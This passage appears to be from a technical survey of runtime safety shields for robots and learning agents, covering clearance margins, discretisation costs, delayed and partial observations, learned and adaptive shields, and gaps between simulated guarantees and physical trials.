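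A rule that treats a range of positions alike has to be safe at the most dangerous position in that range. Kim and colleagues criticise discrete LTL shields for failing to capture a robot's real dynamics. They give a deliberately simplified example of an agent that moves along a line and must never go below zero. Their sample rule forbids the agent to step back by more than 1 when its position x is less than 1. An agent at 0.5 could step back by 0.8 without breaking this rule and end up at −0.3. A safe rule for the whole range from 0 to 1 would have to forbid every backward step, because the agent might be at 0. A rule that uses the exact position only has to forbid backward steps longer than x.

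If position measurements can be off by up to 0.1 metres, a robot 5 centimetres from the edge of a cell may appear to be in the neighbouring one. Reissig and colleagues show with a counterexample that adding this error to the motion model is not enough. In their example, two states, b and c, require different commands, but the sensors can report either one as the other. If the robot is in c and the sensors keep reporting b, the controller sends the wrong command every time and the robot never reaches its goal. The cells have to overlap instead, so that each 0.5-metre cell covers 0.7 metres of floor, and a command has to be safe from anywhere in that range.

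### Speed and clearance

A designer can keep a simple grid by widening every obstacle by the distance the robot needs to stop:

clearance = v · t + v² / (2a) + e,

where v is the speed, t the delay, a the braking rate and e the position error. The shield orders a stop when the robot is about to enter the widened part, which leaves enough room for the robot to come to rest. With the figures above and a position error of 0.1 metres, the clearance is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 metres.

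| Speed | Travel during delay | Braking distance | Clearance | Width left in a 1.8 m corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.045 m | 0.205 m | 1.39 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.125 m | 0.325 m | 1.15 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.80 m | 0.20 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.40 m | 2.00 m | 2.50 m | None |

A grid without headings needs this clearance on every side, because it does not record whether the robot is driving along the corridor or toward a wall. At 1 m/s, the remaining 0.2 metres is narrower than one cell, so the shield would keep the robot out of the corridor. At 0.3 m/s, two cells fit side by side if the grid lines up with the corridor. These figures treat the robot as a point. A robot 0.4 metres wide needs another 0.2 metres on each side, which leaves room for only one cell at 0.3 m/s.

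Driving slowly therefore makes coarse grids workable, but a slow demonstration is weak evidence about faster robots. If the floor is smoother than the designer assumed and the robot brakes only half as hard, at 1 m/s it travels half a metre farther than expected before stopping. At 0.3 m/s the extra distance is only 4.5 centimetres, which is less than the allowance for position error, so a trial could easily miss the mistake.

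The F1/10 car with the command-correcting shield drove at no more than 0.5 m/s. Such cars can reach 40 miles per hour, and stopping from that speed with the same brakes would take about 1,300 times the distance.

### The cost of a finer model

A model that includes headings needs the full clearance only in the direction of travel. If it divides headings into 36 segments of 10 degrees, the robot's true direction is at most 5 degrees from the middle of its segment. A robot whose segment is centred on the corridor's direction drifts sideways by at most 0.7 × sin 5°, or 0.06 metres, while stopping from 1 m/s. With the position error, it needs 0.16 metres of clearance on each side, which leaves 1.48 metres of the corridor open.

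Smaller cells make the model much larger. A room 10 metres square has 400 cells at a width of 0.5 metres and 10,000 at 0.1 metres. With 36 headings and five speeds, the 0.1-metre grid gives a model with 1.8 million states. A safety rule with a six-state automaton, like the one for the water valve, raises this to 10.8 million. Tracking one person's position on the same grid multiplies the 1.8 million by 10,000, to 18 billion.

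Modern algorithms can handle the smaller of these models. Reissig and colleagues computed a controller for a simulated vehicle that patrols a maze, using 51 × 51 positions, 35 headings and 49 combinations of speed and steering angle. The model has about 37 million transitions, so each command in each cell has at least eight possible results on average. On a desktop processor, building the model took 2.25 seconds and finding a controller took 0.54 seconds.

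Their example also shows that a slightly less precise model can make a task unsolvable. To find the possible results of each command, they calculate a limit on how far apart two vehicles that start in the same cell can be after 0.3 seconds. When they replaced these limits with one worst-case limit for all commands, the number of transitions rose by only 16%, but no controller could solve the task. The looser model still satisfied the relation, so any controller found with it would have been safe, but it contained too many movements that the vehicle could never make.

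Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, shrink the problem by modelling only a small square around the robot. Their shield treats everything outside the square as unsafe and combines precomputed shields for whichever cells contain obstacles. If the new surroundings leave it with no safe action, it keeps using the previous shield, which is still valid because the obstacles do not move. They tested it on a simulated robot with a position and a heading. Reducing the cell width from 0.10 to 0.06, with matching changes to the headings, increased the preparation time from about 3 minutes to 19.

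The simulated robot never collided, but it sometimes got stuck. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, but each step in the model lasts only 0.1 seconds, so a physical robot would often have to wait for the update.

This model also treats speed as a command that takes effect immediately. If its lengths are in metres, the top speed is 0.4 m/s and the model allows for a position disturbance of 1 centimetre per step. A robot braking from that speed at 1 m/s² would travel 3.5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second after a command to stop. The model would not account for that movement, so the guarantee would not cover this robot unless the designer enlarged the disturbance or added speed to the state.

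### Models used on the physical robots

Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that a method with a fixed list of actions needs a low-level controller to turn those actions into continuous commands for a real machine. A shield's safety proof covers the actions and usually assumes that the low-level controller carries them out correctly.

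| Robot | What the safety model contains | What it leaves to unverified controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Jaco and Baxter arms (Li and colleagues) | The continuous position of the hand, which moves exactly as commanded | Moving the joints and following the path |
| F1/10 car with a supervisor (Evans and colleagues) | 2.5 cm cells and 41 headings, with one result per steering angle | Holding the speed and steering angle |
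| F1/10 car in the corridor (Ivanov and colleagues) | Continuous position, speed and heading, without sideways slip | Holding the throttle and steering angle |
| Spot (Yang and colleagues) | Places, objects and skills such as "pick up" | Walking, balancing, grasping and avoiding obstacles |
| Jackal (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*) | Regions and objects, with links for drivable routes | Choosing the path and speed, braking and avoiding obstacles |

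Evans and colleagues' supervisor is the closest to the grid shields described here. Its model predicts a single result for each steering angle from a cell, but cars starting in the same cell can end up in different places, even without skidding. If the 41 heading segments divide a full circle, two cars at opposite ends of one segment point almost 9 degrees apart. After driving 40 centimetres from the same point, they are about 6 centimetres apart, which is more than two cells. A proof for this model would therefore not automatically apply to the car.

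The models for Spot and the Jackal are far coarser, but this does little harm for their rules, because stopping 0.7 metres too late rarely puts a robot in the wrong room, except near a doorway. Failed actions are a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues say their monitor can detect any violation in advance if it has "perfect truth value functions and transition model". The transition model is perfect only if "walk to the bedside table" always ends at the bedside table, or if the model lists every other place where Spot might stop.

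The Jackal's command for driving to a region returns whether the robot arrived, so its software can detect a failed trip. But the model includes only the fact that a path exists between two regions, not the path itself, so a robot following an approved plan could still hit a chair on the way.

The two models with continuous positions can represent the distance to a wall or a grill, so they are better suited to preventing collisions. However, the model for the hot-dog arms does not include the elbow.

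Krasowski and colleagues use neither a grid nor a fixed list of actions. They add random changes to an existing controller's commands and check in many sampled runs that it still obeys a temporal-logic rule. Reinforcement learning may then adjust the commands within the same limits, and the researchers test the result again with new samples. By the calculation in the previous section, 299 samples without a violation give 95% confidence that at least 99% of such runs would obey the rule.

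They also tested the learned controller on wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The robots' own software converted the commanded speeds and turning rates into motor signals. A guarantee based on simulated runs covers that software only if the simulator reproduces its effects.

### Shields for delayed observations

The clearance formula handles delay by adding distance, while Cano Córdoba and colleagues include the delay in the safety game. Their shield stores the commands sent since the latest available observation and allows a new command only if it is safe in every situation those commands could have led to. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the delay. To reduce it, the program increases the delay one time step at a time and discards states that are unsafe with a shorter delay.

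The shields were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driver program modified to be more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection. The model divides distance into steps of 2 metres and speed into steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million combinations for the two cars. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of half a second and 167 seconds for a delay of one and a half seconds. With longer delays, the shield made the car brake earlier.

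The shields prevented collisions in every intersection scenario tested, but the researchers do not report how many they tested. They overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power so that the model would cover the simulator's continuous motion. This precaution is sensible but does not prove that the model contains every movement.

In the second scenario, with pedestrians at a crosswalk, the model probably lacked some movements. The car occasionally reached states in which the shield had no safe action available, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute to discretization errors. This could not have happened if the model had contained every movement and the car had started in the winning region. No run violated the safety rule, so counting violations alone would not have revealed the error.

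Delay also makes a robot less useful. In a grid world, a robot had to collect treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. Its score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a three-step delay, and the number of interventions in 2,000 steps rose from about 91 to 122. Each figure is an average over 100 games.

A robot needs much more clearance from a moving person than from a wall. The crosswalk model lets pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s. The robot in the corridor example takes 1.2 seconds to stop from 1 m/s, including the delay, and a person can approach by 2.4 metres in that time. Adding the 0.8 metres for the robot itself gives a clearance of 3.2 metres. At 0.3 m/s the clearance is still 1.2 metres, so driving slowly helps less near people than near walls. A designer who lets people touch a robot at rest can let them come closer once it has stopped.

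All these tests were simulated. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that presents the same delay-resistant shields, also describes tests in CARLA. The shield's guarantee requires a known maximum delay, and a hardware trial could measure how long a real robot's cameras, network and motors take, which the simulator cannot.

### Shields built from learned motion models

When the equations of motion are unknown, a program can estimate them from recorded movements. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, combine a neural network with a statistical method that predicts the next state and calculates a limit on the prediction error. They widen each prediction by this limit and convert it into a range of probabilities for reaching each cell. The shield uses the worst-case values in these ranges and removes actions until the risk of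 breaking the rule is below 5%. The finite model accounts for cell size, random disturbances and learning errors.

In a simulated system with two variables, the learned model was accurate enough for the shield to enforce a rule that depends on past events. Under this rule, a robot that had been in a wet area could not enter the charging station until it had visited a drying area or three time steps had passed. Reed and Lahijanian simulated the shielded system from a million starting points for 1,000 steps each and found no violations.

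Their larger test used a detailed simulator of an Earth-observing satellite. They described the satellite by six quantities, including its battery power and the speed of its reaction wheels, which turn it in space. The training data contained 125,000 recorded steps for each of 35 operating modes. The finite model had 51,450 states and took 17 hours to build, and the shield then took less than five minutes to compute.

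In simulation, 1,000 satellites were given randomly chosen actions for ten orbits. Without a shield, every satellite failed well before the end, usually because it ran out of power. With the shield, all of them remained safe.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result because it covers only the next two minutes. If a satellite really had a 5% risk of failure every two minutes, it would almost certainly fail within ten orbits, about 15 hours in a low orbit. When Reed and Lahijanian asked for a shield that keeps the satellite safe permanently, their program found no safe action in any state. They suspect that the model's six quantities were too few. For example, the model included the speed of the reaction wheels' spin but not its direction.

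Even the two-minute guarantee depends on an upper bound on how irregular the true motion can be. The designer has to supply this bound to calculate the error limits, and the data cannot establish it. For example, a wheeled robot may drive predictably on tiles but abruptly lose its grip on a wet patch. If the recordings contain no wet patches and the bound does not allow for such a sudden change, the calculated limits will be too narrow there.

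## What remains untested outside prepared settings

An unstructured environment is one that nobody has mapped, cleared or arranged for the robot, such as a stranger's kitchen or a hospital corridor during visiting hours. In such places, a shield faces at least seven conditions that laboratories mostly exclude. The table lists the physical trial that came closest to each condition.

| Condition | Nearest physical trial | What the trial left open |
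|---|---|---|
| Objects for which no proposition exists | The Jackal's software added objects to its map during the run, and a language model wrote rules about them | Objects the software cannot recognise |
| People whom the sensors miss or misread | The Jackal detected people with its own sensors | How often it missed one |
| People who react to the robot | People worked beside a Schunk arm, and another arm took blocks from a person's moving hand | Automaton-based shields, because both arms used reachability shields |
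| A changed layout | The Jackal extended its map as it drove | Furniture that somebody moves after the robot has mapped it |
| Poor surfaces | The racing car, which had no shield, drove past shiny surfaces that deflected its lidar | Wet, loose or sloping floors |
| Worn or altered parts | The surgical arm carried weights, and a thinner arm repeated two of the tests | Gradual wear, and any safety rule |
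| Long operation without a reset | The surgical arm traced a circle for about 100 seconds, the longest single run of stated length | Hours or days of work |

A missing proposition does not matter if a broader one covers the object. A rule against touching anything in the robot's path applies to a pram as well as a chair, provided the sensors register it. Rules about particular kinds of object fail more easily. If the list of propositions contains *knife* but not *scalpel*, the automaton receives the same input whether or not a scalpel is on the tray.

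People's reactions to the robot are mainly a problem for probabilistic shields, which rely on an estimate of how often people step into the robot's path. People may do so more often once they learn that the robot always stops. An absolute shield already accounts for the worst reaction, as long as nobody moves faster than the model allows.

Wear gradually makes the motion model less accurate, and this would not be detected in a trial on a new robot. In the earlier corridor example, if wear reduced the robot's braking from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s², its stopping distance from 1 m/s would increase by 12.5 centimetres, which is more than the allowance for position error.

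*From Words to Safety* (2025) describes hardware experiments in cluttered, noisy surroundings. A language model turned spoken-style instructions into constraints for a mobile robot, perception software located the relevant objects, and a safety filter without an automaton enforced the constraints. The filter assumes that each command has exactly one result. When the perception software overestimated the area an object covered, the robot could freeze.

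### Errors that outlast a short trial

Most trials begin with the robot in a known place and the automaton in its starting state. These resets clear the effects of labelling errors that would otherwise persist. Under the hot-dog serving rule, for example, a single false report that a hot dog and a customer are both present moves the automaton from Waiting to Released, where it stays until the next reset.

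Suppose the software makes this mistake once in 10,000 readings, independently each time, and takes ten readings a second. The chance of a false release is about 10% in a 100-second trial and about 97% in an hour.

Long operation also lets small risks accumulate, as with the repeated moves into the wet cell B2. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* contains a theorem about shields that block every action with a risk above λ. If the robot starts safe, perceives its state perfectly and never runs out of permitted actions, then

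P(violation within n steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

A robot that takes one step per second takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour shift, so the designer has to set λ to about one in 2.9 million to keep this bound at 1% for the shift.

### One missed person in 200

Suppose a delivery robot must never enter an occupied room. Its shield is flawless and keeps the robot out whenever the proposition *occupied* is true. The detector that supplies this proposition misses the person on one in 200 attempts to enter an occupied room. Over 1,000 such attempts, the expected number of violations is

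1,000 × 1/200 = 5.

The chance of at least one violation is above 99%.

To see what a better shield could contribute, let b be the probability that a faulty shield lets the robot in even though the detector has found the person. Then

expected violations = 1,000 × (0.005 + 0.995 × b).

If b is 1%, the robot enters about 15 occupied rooms. Removing every fault from the shield reduces b to zero and the total to five. A finer grid, a faster computer or a machine-checked proof cannot reduce the total further, because in those five cases the shield receives the same input as it would for an empty room. A detector that misses one person in 2,000 would reduce the expected number to 0.5.

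Checking each room twice helps if the two errors are independent. The detector then misses a person both times on one attempt in 40,000, so the expected number of violations falls from five to 0.025. But if the detector misses someone because they are asleep under a blanket, it will probably miss them again, and the expected number stays close to five.

A designer could also build the error rate into the shield. Suppose one room in ten is occupied and the detector never reports a person in an empty room. About one in 1,800 of the rooms it labels as empty would then have somebody inside. Because the label is only yes or no, the shield can't tell which of those rooms are dangerous. It has to keep the robot out of every room if its risk limit is stricter than one in 1,800, and otherwise it allows the same entries as before.

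### Shields under partial observation

Under partial observation, the sensors do not fully determine the robot's state. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compute the set of states consistent with the robot's actions and sensor readings so far. Their shield allows an action only if the robot can stay safe afterwards, whichever of those states it is in.

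In the wet-floor example from the first section, suppose the sensors show that the robot is on either A4 or B4. Moving toward the wall is safe from A4 but leads onto the wet cell B3 from B4, so the shield blocks the move. If a later reading rules out B4, the shield allows the move.

Carr and colleagues tested the method on six simulated grid tasks, such as reaching a goal while avoiding patrolling robots. Over 5,000 training episodes, an unshielded learner broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes on average, and a shielded learner never broke it. The unshielded learner was still unsafe when given the set of possible states. Practising behind a shield did not make the learner safe either. It committed 1,867 violations on average after the researchers switched the shield off at 1,000 episodes, compared with 27 when they phased it out gradually.

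The shield needs no probabilities, but the designer has to list every possible movement and every reading that each state could produce. For the delivery robot, that list includes the detector labeling an occupied room as empty. Any room that seems empty might then be occupied, so the shield would keep the robot out of every such room.

Scarbro and Mangal encountered this problem when they compared shields on four simulated benchmarks. In one, an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a taxiway using a vision network that often confuses neighbouring positions. Carr and colleagues' method found no starting point from which safety was certain, so it blocked almost every run.

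Scarbro and Mangal's shield uses estimated error rates, which allows it to accept small risks. With the settings that minimised failures, the aircraft failed by leaving its safe limits in 25.5% of 200 runs and got stuck with no permitted actions in 21.5%. A simpler shield that treats the estimated error rates as exact failed in 35.5% of runs and got stuck in 15.5%. Runs lasted at most 20 steps, and the formal guarantee is weak even over that many. At the strictest setting tested, the guaranteed chance of safety is 95% per step, which comes to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, over 20 steps.

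On the other benchmarks, results depended heavily on the sensors. In a pole-balancing task where the readings almost determine the state, every shield kept 97% to 99% of runs safe. In a grid with 50 states and only three possible readings, Scarbro and Mangal's shield reduced failures to 6% but left 80% of runs stuck. On the largest benchmark, their full calculation was impractical, but a much cruder shield that considers only the latest reading completed about 97% of runs safely.

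*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* tested a shield on a simulated TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot. The researchers calibrated a vision network to output a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. When they raised this probability, the sets grew larger, and the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. The chosen probability holds only for images like those used in the calibration, and a shielded robot may go to places those images don't cover. The researchers leave a safety guarantee for the shielded robot to future work.

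The suggested options for a stuck robot are to take another reading, stop or alert an operator. Stopping is reasonable in an empty corridor, but a robot that stops in a fire exit creates a new hazard.

None of these shields ran on a physical robot. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which the robot has to visit regions in a given order but has only probabilities for where each region is. The method replans the route as the robot gets more information, but it is a planner and does not check the actions of a separate controller.

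### Shields for uncertain probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, replaces each transition probability with a range learned from samples. The shield then plans for the worst values in those ranges. It also tracks risk over the whole run, so small risks cannot add up past a set limit.

The researchers tested the method on a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, but not on a physical robot. They sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times. Their shields met the required safety level, whereas shields built from single best estimates often missed it with small or moderate samples. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the estimated ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The measured safety rates come from only 15 episodes in each of three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than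 the measurements.

Samples cannot show that an event never happens. If a dry-looking cell is slippery on one visit in 10,000, there is still a 14% chance that 20,000 samples include no slip. The researchers therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that no transition is rarer than a known minimum. Both assumptions are hard to justify for a floor where someone may later spill oil. The method also takes the labels as given, so it would not help the delivery robot.

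### Shields that change during operation

Georgescu and colleagues tested their adaptive shield in a simulation of the mine. Methane and high water never occurred together during training but could in the final test. The adaptive shield complied with the corrected rules in every test episode, while the fixed shields complied in none. The corrected rules no longer require pumping while methane is present, so perfect compliance does not mean that the mine stayed dry.

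A second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must return to the surface before its oxygen runs out. The researchers doubled the rate of oxygen loss once the level fell to 48 units. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every test episode with the standard fixed shield and in none with the adaptive shield.

The rate of oxygen use changed when 48 units remained, a level chosen so that the original goals stayed achievable. The deepest position is 92 units down and the submarine rises 4 units per step, so surfacing from there takes 23 steps and, at the new rate, 46 units of oxygen. If the change had come at 40 units with the submarine at the bottom, no repair could have brought it to the surface before its oxygen ran out.

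Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, begin with the worst case and relax the shield as measurements arrive. They prove safety once, for a formula that contains limits on unknown quantities, and a program tightens those limits during operation. In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. Suppose it travels at 20 m/s and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s² on level ground. If the slope could reduce this by up to 0.5 m/s², the train needs

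20² / (2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 400 metres

to stop. Once measurements show that the slope ahead costs at most 0.2 m/s², 250 metres is enough, and the shield can let the train brake 150 metres later. Because noisy measurements can mislead, the designer limits the total probability of a wrong estimate in advance. In most of the experiments, this limit was one in ten million per episode.

Feng and colleagues ran four simulations: two with trains, one with a robot looking for a bridge at night, and one with aircraft avoiding a collision. No shielded agent crashed, while unshielded agents crashed between 94 and 987 times during training, depending on the task. A shield that never relaxed its limits also prevented every crash, so adapting the limits improved performance but had no measurable effect on safety. Performance improved most for the robot looking for the bridge, which failed to learn the task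 when the shield could not adapt.

Starting from the worst case is safer for a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, because the shield protects people before it has collected any data, whereas Georgescu and colleagues' repair begins only after an assumption has failed. But Feng and colleagues' program can learn only the quantities the designer listed as unknown, and the proof still assumes that the equations of motion and the description of the measurement noise are correct. Neither method was tested on a physical robot.

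### Can a robot monitor its own assumptions?

Georgescu and colleagues argue that a shield always depends on assumptions about its environment, even when nobody states them. If the designer writes them as formulas, a program can check them while the robot works, and engineers can read how and why the rules changed. Feng and colleagues also favour explicit limits. They object that some adaptive shields rely on Gaussian processes, a statistical way of estimating unknown functions, whose assumptions are "nearly impossible to validate experimentally". On this view, a shield is a good basis for open settings because a robot can detect when the shield's stated assumptions no longer hold.

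Other researchers see the main difficulty in the shield's assumptions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* argues that existing shields either assume perfect perception or require a mathematical model of how the robot's surroundings produce its camera images, and that such a model may be infeasible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, and lists obtaining a reliable world model as an open problem. Obi and colleagues raise a similar objection about specifications, which may have no rule for some hazards. All these researchers develop safety layers themselves, so the dispute is about how much a shield can achieve without better perception and rules.

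Monitoring can detect a broken assumption when the data conflict with it, as when the sensors report methane and high water together, or when the robot's measured motion shows it sliding on a cell that the map lists as dry. It cannot detect a missed person this way, because the label "empty" is consistent with everything else the program receives. Detecting that error takes a second source of information, such as a pressure mat inside the door, which has its own error rate.

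Failures on real robots mostly support the second view. Lidar faults caused most of the racing car's crashes, and errors in rules or perception caused all four of the CORE system's failures on Spot. There is less physical evidence for monitoring, because no trial in the table tested whether a shield could detect a false assumption and recover before anyone was harmed.
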